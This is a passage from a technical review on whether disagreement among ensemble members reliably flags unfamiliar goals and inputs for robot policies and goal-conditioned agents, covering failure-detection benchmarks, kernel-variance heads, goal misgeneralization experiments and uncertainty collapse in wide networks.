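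Disagreement was much less informative about which starting scenes of the same task would lead to failure, with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. This is partly a limitation of the test, because after the ten rounds, 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs that started from the same scene. Even a perfect score could not have predicted individual results well. The group therefore built a second set of tests in which they deliberately altered the robot's inputs.

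### Changing only the instruction

For these tests, Keller and colleagues trained new pairs of policies on all 379 demonstrations of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, so every original instruction was familiar. They altered the instruction either at the start or 100 steps into a run, and measured how well velocity-field disagreement separated altered cases from unaltered ones. For comparison, they used a detector that takes only the instruction as input and measures its distance from the training instructions.

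| Change to the instruction | Timing | AUROC, disagreement | AUROC, instruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong paraphrase | Start | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Synonyms for all objects | Start | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| One typo, not in an object's name | Start | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Translation into German | Start | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Another task's instruction, its objects absent | Start | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Strong paraphrase | Mid-run | 0.90 | 1.00 |
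| Switch to another task's instruction | Mid-run | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| "Do not" added | Mid-run | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The rows with another task's instruction are the best news for ensembles. They are new pairings of a familiar instruction with a familiar scene, so a detector that reads only the instruction can't do better than guess. The members disagreed anyway, with an AUROC of 0.97 at the start of a run and 0.92 in the middle. (In the mid-run test, the new instruction named missing objects for eight of the ten tasks.)

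Adding "do not" gave the most worrying result. The words reverse the meaning of the instruction, but disagreement was higher with them than without them only 63% of the time. The timing doesn't explain this, because a paraphrase in the middle of a run scored 0.90. The change was also visible to the policy, since the detector that read only the instruction separated the two cases perfectly.

One plausible explanation is that both members carried on with the original task. An instruction with "do not" in front still contains every word that the policy has learned to act on, and demonstrations of a task don't teach it that those two words matter. Results from the group's other detectors are consistent with this. The change was easiest to detect in the instruction before the backbone processed it (1.00), harder in the backbone's output for the instruction (0.90), and hardest inside the action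 expert (0.78). Information about the change seems to fade on the way to the actions, and the ensemble compares only the actions.

This is an inference, and there are other explanations. The two members would also have agreed if both had understood the negation and stopped. The test was small, with only two starting scenes per task. But SmolVLA does not simply ignore wording, since strong paraphrases reduced its success from 79% to 13% in a related test. It apparently reacts strongly to rewording that preserves the goal and, judging by disagreement, only weakly to rewording that reverses it. An engineer could reasonably check the instruction text separately, alongside the ensemble.

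The table also omits an important case, feasible new goals that use familiar words in a familiar scene. One LIBERO-10 task is to put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow and white mug on the right plate. Swapping "left" and "right" would create such a goal. If ensemble members respond mainly to unfamiliar wording, they might miss the swap, as they mostly missed the negation.

### Familiar goals in unfamiliar words

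An alarm about a paraphrased goal is reasonable even though a person would call the goal familiar, because the policy receives only the sentence and not the goal behind it. During fine-tuning, the policy learned to connect particular sentences with particular movements, and the training data do not determine what it should do with a different sentence. Even a single typo raised disagreement in most cases.

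The alarm was still often useful, because the original policy was likely to fail on these instructions. Keller and colleagues trained a second policy on altered inputs, including paraphrases. On strong paraphrases, the new policy succeeded 58% of the time and the original 13%. With synonyms for the objects, the figures were 68% and 27%. Rewording the instructions to match those used in training could probably have prevented many of the original policy's failures, so the right response to such an alarm may be to ask for a rewording rather than refuse the task.

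In other cases, an unfamiliar input did little or no harm. Slight noise in the camera images raised some detectors' scores without reducing the success rate. One of the group's detectors caught some alterations almost perfectly, but their effects ranged from a drop of less than 20 percentage points in the success rate to complete failure. Scene changes that it caught only moderately well lowered the rate by about 40 points. Overall, alterations that were easier to detect tended to do more damage, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but the group chose the alterations, and a different selection could change these figures.

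Even when an alarm correctly predicts failure, handing over control helps only if the replacement will do better. With the wrist camera blacked out, the sturdier policy succeeded in half of the runs, while the original always failed. Moving the main camera hurt both policies about equally, so handing over would have gained little. With the target object partly hidden, the sturdier policy did 9 points worse than the original.

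### Measuring distance from the training data directly

If disagreement mostly reflects a lack of nearby training data, a program could measure that with a single policy. Keller and colleagues do this with kernel-variance heads, small programs that read a policy's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the network represents its input. A head stores the embeddings of the training demonstrations and computes how well they cover a new one, *z*:

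u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z), with k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²).

Z contains the stored embeddings, and K holds the similarities between them. The number ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ is a small constant. With one stored embedding at distance *d*, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/(1 + λ), which is almost 0 at the stored example, 0.63 at distance ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The formula gives the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. It doesn't contain any actions, so the head needs no training beyond storing the embeddings and factorising one matrix.

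The group tested two heads that cover the whole input, one reading the backbone's output and the other reading the last layers of the action expert. The table compares them with a two-policy ensemble.

| Measure | Backbone head | Action-expert head | Velocity-field disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with task failure | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean AUROC, 17 changes at the start | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
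| Mean AUROC, 12 changes mid-run | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| AUROC for "do not" | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Success after choosing demonstrations | 65.7% | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Minutes to prepare and score, per round | 1.0 | 12.0 | 43.8 |
| Minutes to score 500 starting scenes | 0.8 | 8.9 | 38.8 |

The heads were as accurate as the ensemble or slightly more accurate. The action-expert head was clearly better than the ensemble on 12 of the 17 changes at the start and clearly worse on none. When the methods were used to choose demonstrations, their success rates were too close to rank them with three seeds. The ensemble reached only 61.9% here, compared with 67.1% in the original study. All three methods beat random selection, which reached 54.7%.

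The difference in computing time is much larger. Most of the ensemble's 43.8 minutes per round went into training the second policy, which would take longer with larger policies. The gap in scoring time may narrow in practice, though. Römer and colleagues have a version of their score for use during a run that needs less computation, and it makes a two-member ensemble only 19% to 53% slower than a single policy.

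A head can also take a single input, as the instruction-only detector in the earlier table does. If only the instruction head gives a high score, the robot could ask for a reworded instruction, and if only the wrist-camera head does, someone could check the camera. Nobody has tested whether such requests lead to better outcomes.

The heads rely on the policy representing different situations differently. If its embeddings place an unfamiliar instruction next to a familiar one, the head's score will wrongly indicate good coverage. A low score also shows only that the policy trained on something similar, not that it can do the task. Keller and colleagues did not compare their heads with simpler measures of distance, which might work as well. They tested only one kind of policy, and only in simulation.

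### Imitating an ensemble with one policy

Another way to avoid training more policies is to make noisy copies of one. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Lee and Har make four copies of π₀.₅, a larger VLA, each with small random changes to some of the backbone weights. They give the original and the copies the same starting noise and measure the variance of the five policies' actions. If training has taught the policy well what to do in a situation, small changes to its weights should have little effect on its actions.

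The method detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866 across 12 sets of altered simulated tasks. Generating several chunks from the unaltered policy with different noise scored 0.814 and was worse on all 12 sets. In one run, the plate had moved, but the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had been during training. The alarm went off before the robot failed. On one set where objects had moved, however, the method's AUROC was only 0.64. It scored 0.862 on a real arm that had to pick up a black cup after training on a green one, but random network distillation scored 0.948.

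The amount of noise must be chosen carefully. The best setting was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the real arm, where 0.3 reduced the AUROC to 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the real arm's setting using ten failed runs, so the method needs some failures for tuning, though no further training.

Lee and Har didn't include a trained ensemble in their comparison, but Römer and colleagues tested a similar substitute for one, a noisy copy of the policy. On their real arm, the copy gave a balanced accuracy of 68%, compared with 70% for a separately trained second member under the same reduced computation. Using the copy avoided training a second policy but saved hardly any time during a run. Lee and Har changed positions, surroundings and the appearance of objects, but never the instruction. Noisy copies might be poor at detecting misunderstood instructions, since they all stay close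 to one policy and probably inherit its interpretation.

*Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces random copies with a calculation of how uncertainty in the weights of the policy's last layer spreads through the steps that turn noise into actions. It treats those weights as more uncertain where the training data constrain them less.

Their main contribution is correcting an error in BayesDiff, an earlier method that in effect draws new weights at every step. Suppose uncertain weights add an unknown error *e*, with variance σ², to the velocity. With ten steps of length 0.1 and the same weights throughout, the errors add up to *e*, so the final variance is σ². If new weights were drawn at each step, the errors would be independent and largely cancel, and the final variance would be σ²/10. Using more steps would then make the policy look more certain without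 any new data. In the group's tests, BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of the correct variance, while the corrected method was within 0.2% of it.

The better of the corrected method's two versions detected failures with 79% accuracy on nine simulated tasks that π₀.₅ had not trained on, the best result among methods that need only one trained policy. On a second, simpler benchmark, ensembles of two trained policies did better. When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used the method to choose demonstrations for SmolVLA, average success was 3.5 percentage points higher than with random selection, a larger gain than a two-policy ensemble achieved. The method stores 75 megabytes of extra data, while a second policy would take 1.2 gigabytes. However, it needs 3.4 seconds per decision with SmolVLA, which is acceptable for choosing demonstrations but too slow for most robots in motion.

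The group also tested instructions at three levels of detail, from specific to vague, with the camera images unchanged. Success should fall as instructions become vaguer, but all the methods' scores stayed almost flat when they used only the last layer. When the group added embeddings of the images, instruction and robot state, nearly all the scores rose as the instructions became vaguer. As with "do not", the policy contained information about the instruction, but that information had little effect close to the actions. The rise may partly reflect unfamiliar wording, because the group fitted the method to successful runs with the specific instructions.

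All of these methods produce a score but don't decide what the robot should do. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) presents a detector that decides before the robot moves. It compares SmolVLA's embeddings of the scene and instruction with those from past successful runs, and a small network then selects whether to act, think or refuse. In the "think" case, the backbone adds a description of the scene to the instruction, and the detector scores the result again. The robot then refuses the task unless it now looks familiar. Izzo and colleagues report an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of up to 87.5%. Because the network was trained on failed runs to recognize when to refuse, it may miss impossible goals of a new kind, as may Zhao and colleagues' evaluator.

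## Why ensemble members can agree and all be wrong

An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar goal even if every member is well trained, provided they all make the same guess. The usual argument for expecting this runs as follows:

1. The training data fit more than one reading of the goal.
2. The members share an architecture, a dataset and a training objective. They therefore share an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution among those that fit the data equally well.
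3. That bias is strong enough to pick the same reading in every member, whatever the random starting weights.
4. The members therefore agree about a goal that the data do not settle.

The weakest step is the claim that the bias is strong. If it were weak, each member's interpretation of an unfamiliar goal would depend on its starting weights, so members would interpret the goal differently and their disagreement would flag it as intended.

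When the bias is strong, no formula for disagreement gets round the problem. Write each member's estimate as

Vₖ = V* + b + eₖ,

where V* is the true value, *b* is the error that the training method makes on average, and eₖ is member *k*'s own deviation from that average. Subtracting the ensemble's mean gives

Vₖ − V̄ = eₖ − ē,

so *b* cancels and the disagreement depends only on the individual deviations. In the earlier example of a goal that five critics all misread, suppose the true value is 0. The shared error is then about 0.89 and the disagreement is 0.014. Adding a thousand more critics would only measure the 0.014 more precisely.

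Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this leaves current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete, because nobody can compute *b* without knowing the truth. They illustrate the problem with a curve that swings up and down about seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and is smooth after that. The data have almost no noise on the left and more towards the right. Regularisation, which pushes networks towards simpler solutions, kept a deep ensemble from following the swings. The members smoothed them over in much the same way, so they agreed on the left even though they were systematically wrong there.

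Their noise estimates did rise there, because a network that estimates noise cannot distinguish its own errors from randomness in the data. A detector that ignores aleatoric uncertainty would miss this increase, the only sign of trouble. A new goal would not produce even that sign, because errors show up only where there are data to compare with the predictions.

Jiménez and colleagues also object that a deep ensemble captures variation from training randomness but not from the choice of data. This is probably the smaller problem, since Jain and Bates found that training randomness accounts for most of the variation. But neither kind of variation includes *b*.

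### Goals that the training data leave open

Video-game agents provide the best-known examples of training data that fit several goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the only reward was for reaching a yellow diagonal line. "Go to the yellow object" and "go to the line" earned exactly the same reward. The group then put a yellow gem and a red line in each maze, and the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. (They left out runs in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.)

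This agent's reward never changes, so it is not goal-conditioned. The line in the maze corresponds to the delivery robot's picture of the blue mat.

In a second game, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the group moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behaviour, so the coin's fixed position in training was part of the cause.

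It was not the whole cause, though. In another maze, the group trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. Agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, so an inductive bias can apparently persist even when some of the training data contradicts it.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. This supports the claim of a strong shared bias, but a handful of seeds is too few to estimate how often exceptions occur.

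### What stayed the same across seeds and what changed

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the yellow-line experiment with over 1,000 agents. They found that in the original version, shrinking each image before passing it to the agent made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The original agent may sometimes have chosen the gem because the line was invisible.

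Their own maze is a simpler 5 × 5 grid in which both shapes survive the shrinking. It also cut training time from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes per agent. Agents within a group differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. The table shows some results for groups of 100.

| Training goal | Background | Choice in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Yellow gem or red line | Most strongly preferred the gem; several had no preference |
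| Yellow line | Textured | Yellow gem or green line | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, many without a strong preference |
| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace most of the results for yellow lines to how computers store images, rather than to an apparent preference between colour and shape. Each image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks exactly like its training goal. If it uses the red channel, a green line on a black background is invisible and the agent sees only the gem.

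This explains why agents split over the green line, but not why they nearly all preferred the gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that preference came from the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels. When they retrained the agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more similar. If they are right, an irrelevant feature of the shared training data pushed most of the agents towards the same choice.

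The channel explanation is incomplete. Across the agents trained on black backgrounds, a preference for green over red lines explained 56% of the variation in preference for the gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected the agents trained on a red line to agree, because a pure red line appears in only one channel, and they have no explanation for the even split. People may find it hard to predict which ambiguities an ensemble will reveal.

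### What a small ensemble would have revealed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not combine their agents into ensembles, but their results allow rough estimates of how often ensemble members would agree. If half of all seeds lead to one choice and half to the other, five independently trained members would all agree only about 6% of the time. Two members would agree half of the time, and most of the robot-policy ensembles discussed earlier had only two.

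If 95% of seeds lead to the same choice, every member would make that choice in about 77% of five-member ensembles. Rarer exceptions are even easier to miss. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line, so about 1% of five-member ensembles would include an agent like that.

Critics that have learned different goals can also give the same value estimate. Suppose the delivery robot receives the picture of the blue mat in its new corner, and stands ten steps from both the new corner and the north corner, where the mat used to be. Three critics have learned "go to the north corner" and two have learned "go to the mat". With γ = 0.9, all five estimate a value of 0.35, because both places are ten steps away.

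Comparing the critics' estimates for a particular action helps only a little. For a step north, the three critics estimate 0.35 and the other two 0.28, so the standard deviation is about 0.03, below the earlier alarm threshold of 0.05. An ensemble of policies would do much better here. Three policies would go north and two south, giving a mutual information of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1.

An agent's behaviour may also be a poor guide to what its critic has learned. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's value estimates peaked just before the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall permeable, the policy walked through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The policy had apparently learned "go right" and the critic "go to the wall", so the members of a critic ensemble could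 all agree on one wrong goal while the members of a policy ensemble agreed on another.

### When a shared bias decides the reading

Experiments with simple classifiers suggest when ensemble members will agree. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) compares ensembles on two artificial datasets. In one, several features are equally easy to learn, and each is enough to predict the class. Networks with different starting weights relied on different features, and combining the networks improved accuracy.

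In the other dataset, a straight line can separate most of the examples by class using one feature, but that feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. The remaining features are more reliable but harder to learn, because the classes alternate in seven bands. Every network used only the first feature, so they all misclassified the same examples and the ensemble was no better than its members.

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for networks with a single hidden layer. If a straight boundary can separate the training classes, the network depends mainly on the single direction that separates them, however many other, more complex features are available. The paper also reports that networks trained on real photographs, including ones of land birds and water birds, depended on only a few directions in the data.

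The mazes fit this pattern reasonably well, since the red and green channels are about equally easy to use on a black background and agents split between them. An ensemble should therefore work well when the possible readings of the goal are equally simple, and worst when the wrong reading is much simpler than the right one. For the delivery robot, "north corner" might be simpler if the network receives coordinates and "blue mat" if it receives images, so the engineer's choice of input could determine which mistake all members share.

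Ensemble members with different architectures may still agree on wrong answers. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, built ensembles of four image classifiers with different architectures and training methods but similar accuracy. On shifted data (test images that differ systematically from the training images), these ensembles did no better than their accuracy on familiar images predicted. This evidence is indirect because the test measured accuracy rather than disagreement, but it suggests that members can share important errors just by learning from the same data.

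Ensemble members also disagree less when they share training history. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models together at first and then separately. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, following a power law. The robot policies described earlier are an extreme case, because every member was fine-tuned from the same pretrained policy. That may help explain why pairs of SmolVLA policies mostly failed to disagree about "do not". Sharing layers makes members even less independent, and it brought back the false shortcuts in the route planner.

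### Confidence on shifted data

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the largest comparison of its time, mostly confirmed ensembles' good reputation for handling data that differs from the training data. It tested ten-member ensembles and several rival methods on images, text and advertising data. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Ensembles were the most accurate method on distorted images, and under strong distortion their confidence matched their accuracy better than that of other methods. Ensembles of five members gave most of the benefit.

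But every method's uncertainty estimates became worse as the shift increased. An ensemble that is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident on familiar images may be right less often at the same confidence on blurred ones. This test measured the confidence of the combined prediction, which reflects each member's own uncertainty as well as the disagreement between members, so it doesn't show how disagreement alone behaved.

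In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) plotted disagreement among networks that predict a scene's shading from a photograph. As distortions made the predictions worse, the standard deviation across a deep ensemble rose at first, then levelled off at about 0.15 while the error kept growing. In the algebra above, *b* kept increasing after the spread of eₖ had stopped growing.

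If familiar images rarely score above 0.05, a detector with a threshold of 0.05 still catches cases on the plateau. But bad and terrible cases there get similar scores, which matters if the robot should slow down for bad cases and stop for terrible ones. Mistakes that produce no disagreement are more serious because their scores never reach the threshold.

### Whether disagreement adds anything to one network

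Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement contains information that a single network lacks. Their starting point is the identity

U(average prediction) = disagreement + average U(member), with U(p) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability of class *i* and disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. Suppose there are two classes, one member gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each member's own uncertainty is 0.18 and the disagreement is 0.32. They add up to 0.50, the uncertainty of the 50:50 average.

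Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, but the difference almost disappeared between images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. If every member is about 80% sure of its label for each of two photographs, their disagreement hardly helps to identify which photograph came from the shifted dataset.

This is a serious result for classifiers, but it may not apply to value functions. A classifier's probabilities already provide a measure of uncertainty, while a critic outputs only a single value, so disagreement may be the only sign of uncertainty available. The shifted images also belonged to the same classes as the training images, whereas a new goal is arguably more like a class absent from the training data.

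Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with one wider network of similar accuracy. For each image, they measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. With their error measure, the average gain from combining members equals the members' disagreement. Disagreement therefore seems to indicate where a larger network would do better, which is not necessarily where data are missing.

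Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single image network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion. This may be compatible with the result from Abe and colleagues, who chose a wider network that matched the ensemble's accuracy. A network with twice the filters may still have been less accurate than the ensemble. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, but they object to treating the members' disagreement as a trustworthy measure of uncertainty.

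### Why disagreement can measure capacity

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) explains the link to larger networks with a simplified model. Each member computes D fixed random features of its input, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them. Because D is larger than N, the number of training examples, many sets of weights fit every example exactly. Training selects the set with the smallest weights.

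Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such members is exactly the prediction of a single member with infinitely many features. The variance of the members' predictions at an input x is therefore

Var[h(x)] = E[ (h(x) − h∞(x))² ],

where h is a random member and h∞ is the infinitely wide one. In other words, disagreement measures how far a member is, on average, from what it would predict with unlimited capacity.

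This formula contains no term for the correct answer. If h∞ sends the delivery robot to the north corner, the members will scatter around that answer whether or not it is correct, and wider members will scatter less. This makes the shared-bias argument exact, but only for a model whose features don't change during training.

The result is less bleak if the features follow a Gaussian distribution. The variance then becomes

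Var[h(x)] = r²(x) · C / (D − N − 1).

C is the same for every input, and r²(x) measures how poorly the training examples cover x. Keller and colleagues' kernel-variance heads compute essentially the same score for robot policies. Disagreement would then be a good measure of missing data. With more realistic ReLU features, however, the group found large differences between the ensemble's variance and r²(x), and in general the variance has no standard interpretation as uncertainty.

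The Gaussian formula also predicts that variance falls as members become wider, even without new data. With 6 training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides the variance by about 10 and the standard deviation by 3.2.

### Larger members, smaller disagreements

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this kind of shrinkage epistemic uncertainty collapse. It is easiest to see with groups of networks. Kirsch took 24 networks trained to recognise everyday objects, divided them into equal groups, and measured disagreement between the groups' average predictions. Averaging cancels the networks' individual deviations, and if these are independent, the standard deviation of averages over 12 networks is about 3.5 times smaller than that of single networks. As expected, disagreement about photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never trained on, fell as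 the groups grew.

Kirsch hypothesises that a wide network does something similar internally, since its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then act like an ensemble of ensembles. In one test, Kirsch trained several ten-member ensembles to recognise handwritten digits, each with wider networks than the last. Wider members disagreed less, both about digits and about pictures of clothing, while their accuracy on digits stayed about the same.

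In another test, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off a different subset of its weights for each. Their disagreement nearly matched that of a separately trained ensemble. This is consistent with the hypothesis that internal averaging causes the collapse, but Kirsch notes that it doesn't prove it.

Infinite width alone need not remove all disagreement between ensemble members. Kirsch also suggests a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all members supposedly converge to the same function, but whether they do depends on their initial functions. In the earlier formula for wide networks, f(x) = f₀(x) + c · (y − f₀(X)), setting the initial function f₀ to zero gives every member f(x) = c · y. With random initial functions, members still differ wherever *c* is below 1, which is why Zanger and colleagues could derive a useful uncertainty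 score for infinitely wide networks.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a newer test on language models, using 72 comparisons between public models and 35 settings of their own small ones. They divide a model's avoidable error into two parts. The visible part disappears when the members' predictions are combined, and it measures their disagreement. The invisible part remains, and it includes mistakes all the members share. As the number of parameters N grows, the visible part shrinks in proportion to N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20.

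Disagreement declines slowly as models grow. In the Qwen family, γ is 0.118, so models ten times larger have about 24% less disagreement. Their invisible error falls faster, by about 47%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error in larger models, which makes the trend less worrying than the word "collapse" suggests. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how unpredictable the text is.

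These figures are averages over ordinary text, so the invisible error could be small overall but large for a few ambiguous inputs, which are the ones that matter for detecting a misread goal.

### When the right ranking is enough

Defenders of ensembles can reply that a detector only needs to score unfamiliar goals higher than familiar ones, even if its uncertainties are inaccurate. If widening the members divides every score by 3.2, the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. The engineer only has to reset the threshold, since the old one of 0.05 would miss a goal whose score had fallen from 0.15 to 0.047.

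This reply works in only some of the experiments, because collapse sometimes damages the ranking. In Kirsch's test with digits and clothing, AUROC improved slightly as the members became wider, even though their disagreement shrank. In the test with groups of networks, AUROC fell slowly as width increased. Kirsch also cites earlier work in which detection became much worse with width for similar networks trained on photographs of objects.

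Using disagreement only to rank goals by unfamiliarity does not help when the members all misread a goal in the same way, because that goal may score no higher than a familiar one. The members would need to interpret the goal differently, which neither better calibration nor a larger ensemble would make them do.

### How far image classifiers resemble goal-conditioned agents

The evidence about simple features probably carries over fairly well to goal-conditioned agents. Critics and policies are neural networks trained by similar methods, often on images, and the maze agents split over the red and green channels much as classifiers split over equally simple features. Results about blur and noise carry over less directly, because blur and noise degrade an otherwise recognisable image, whereas the picture of the mat in its new corner is clear and combines familiar parts in a new way.

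Because the evidence about collapse depends on the size of the ensemble members, it is more relevant to robot policies with hundreds of millions of parameters than to the small critics used in most maze experiments.

Shared errors may do more harm in an agent than in a classifier because critics learn largely from their own predictions. A shared error can therefore spread back along a route, just as disagreement can. If every critic overestimates the value of a square by 0.89 and γ is 0.9, each will overestimate the square before it by 0.80 and the one before that by 0.72, and the critics will still agree at every square.

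Agents also search for high values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a supervised prediction error is often just an error, whereas a policy looks for actions with high predicted returns and so can find the places where a learned model is wrong. Penalising disagreement discourages some of these mistakes, but not the ones that ensemble members share. Suppose a planner subtracts one standard deviation from the mean value of each candidate goal in the earlier table. The new goal's score falls from 0.56 to 0.32, but the misread goal's falls only from 0.89 to 0.88. The planner would choose the misread goal over every other goal, including the familiar one at 0.80.

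## Diversity from resampled data, separate networks and random priors

Making ensemble members less alike can reduce the mistakes they share. An engineer can vary each member's training data, its network, or a random function built into it, without knowing in advance which goals will be unfamiliar. The added differences help a detector only if they appear mainly on unfamiliar goals. If members also differ more on familiar goals, the alarm threshold has to rise, which removes much of the benefit.

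### Resampled data have the same gaps

Resampling changes how often each member trains on a recorded trip, but it can't add unrecorded trips. If none of the delivery robot's 1,000 trips went to the annex, no resampled dataset will include a trip there. The members can then disagree about the annex only if their different samples of other trips lead them to extrapolate differently.

Recording more trips in the same way may not help either. In an example from Chenreddy and Delage, a cautious operator replaces a machine early, before it wears out. Even a huge log of that operator's decisions, or any resample of it, therefore contains little about running a worn machine.

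Sparse rewards make this worse. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) fitted ensembles to eleven points on a line, where every target was zero except the rightmost. The ensemble trained on resampled data disagreed widely to the right of the points but hardly at all to the left, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. An ensemble whose members differed only in their starting weights agreed almost everywhere, so random starting weights are not a dependable source of disagreement. Members trained only on failures may also predict zero for new goals, as with the locked doors.

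Resampling also makes the members less accurate. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) compares naive resampling with training every member on all the data. Resampling gave larger errors on all eight datasets, by 3% to 38%.

### What a shared trunk hides

Most networks that process images or sentences have an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features, and further layers that use those features to produce a value or an action. Ensemble members can share one encoder, often called the trunk, and keep separate final layers. This saves a lot of computation, but members can then disagree only about differences that the trunk preserves. If the trunk gives the blue mat the same features in its new corner as in its old one, each member assigns both pictures the same value, and since the members agree about the old picture, they also agree about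 the new one. Something similar probably brought back the false shortcuts when critics shared their image layers.

*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) describes the loss using mutual information. Write θ for the weights of the trunk, φ for the few weights that differ between members, and Y for the prediction. The total epistemic uncertainty about an input x splits into two parts:

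I(Y; θ, φ | x) = I(Y; θ | x) + I(Y; φ | x, θ).

An ensemble with one trunk cannot measure the first part, and it measures the second for only one value of θ. The paper argues that the trunk cannot represent unfamiliar inputs, so the useful disagreement is in the first part. Consistent with this, detection was weak with pretrained image networks.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested BatchEnsemble, a method whose members share most of their weights. On a standard set of small photographs, it behaved more like one network than like an ensemble, while fully separate networks were best at distinguishing familiar from unfamiliar images. This is fairly strong evidence against extreme sharing, but it does not show how much sharing is safe. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, lists as an open question whether members that differ only in their last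 layers can recover most of the benefit of separate networks.

Separate weights do not guarantee different answers, though. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained graph networks, which process data arranged as linked points, such as a road system, converged to very similar functions. Even on shifted data, where their errors grew, combining the networks improved the score for their predicted probabilities by less than 3%.

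### Ensembles from one pretrained model

Ensembles of large models usually consist of fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, like the robot policies described earlier. According to Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, such copies tend to end up in the same region of possible solutions and differ too little to provide the usual benefits of an ensemble.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves more memory but restricts the members further. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less the later they separate in training. They regard this as a limit on LoRA ensembles, because the members all start from a finished model and so separate very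 late.

Several results from 2026 suggest that engineers can recover some of the lost diversity:

- *ST-LoRA* (2026) trained ensembles to label parts of farm images. LoRA members were less diverse than fully trained ones, but training on randomly altered images narrowed the gap, and the LoRA members' mutual information then exceeded that of the full networks.
- *POETS* (2026) built an ensemble of language-model policies from LoRA corrections to the last layer. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 increased diversity. Giving each member its own random weighting of the training examples, a form of resampling, proved to be a key source of diversity too.
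- *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) attached several output heads to one language model. Five heads with different LoRA ranks and dropout rates (the fraction of units switched off at random in training) gave a better epistemic signal than fifteen heads with identical settings.

The *POETS* result is a partial exception to the case against resampling. When members share almost everything else, different data may be one of the few things that can make them differ. But none of these changes gives the members different pretrained models, so they may all keep any misunderstanding that comes from pretraining.

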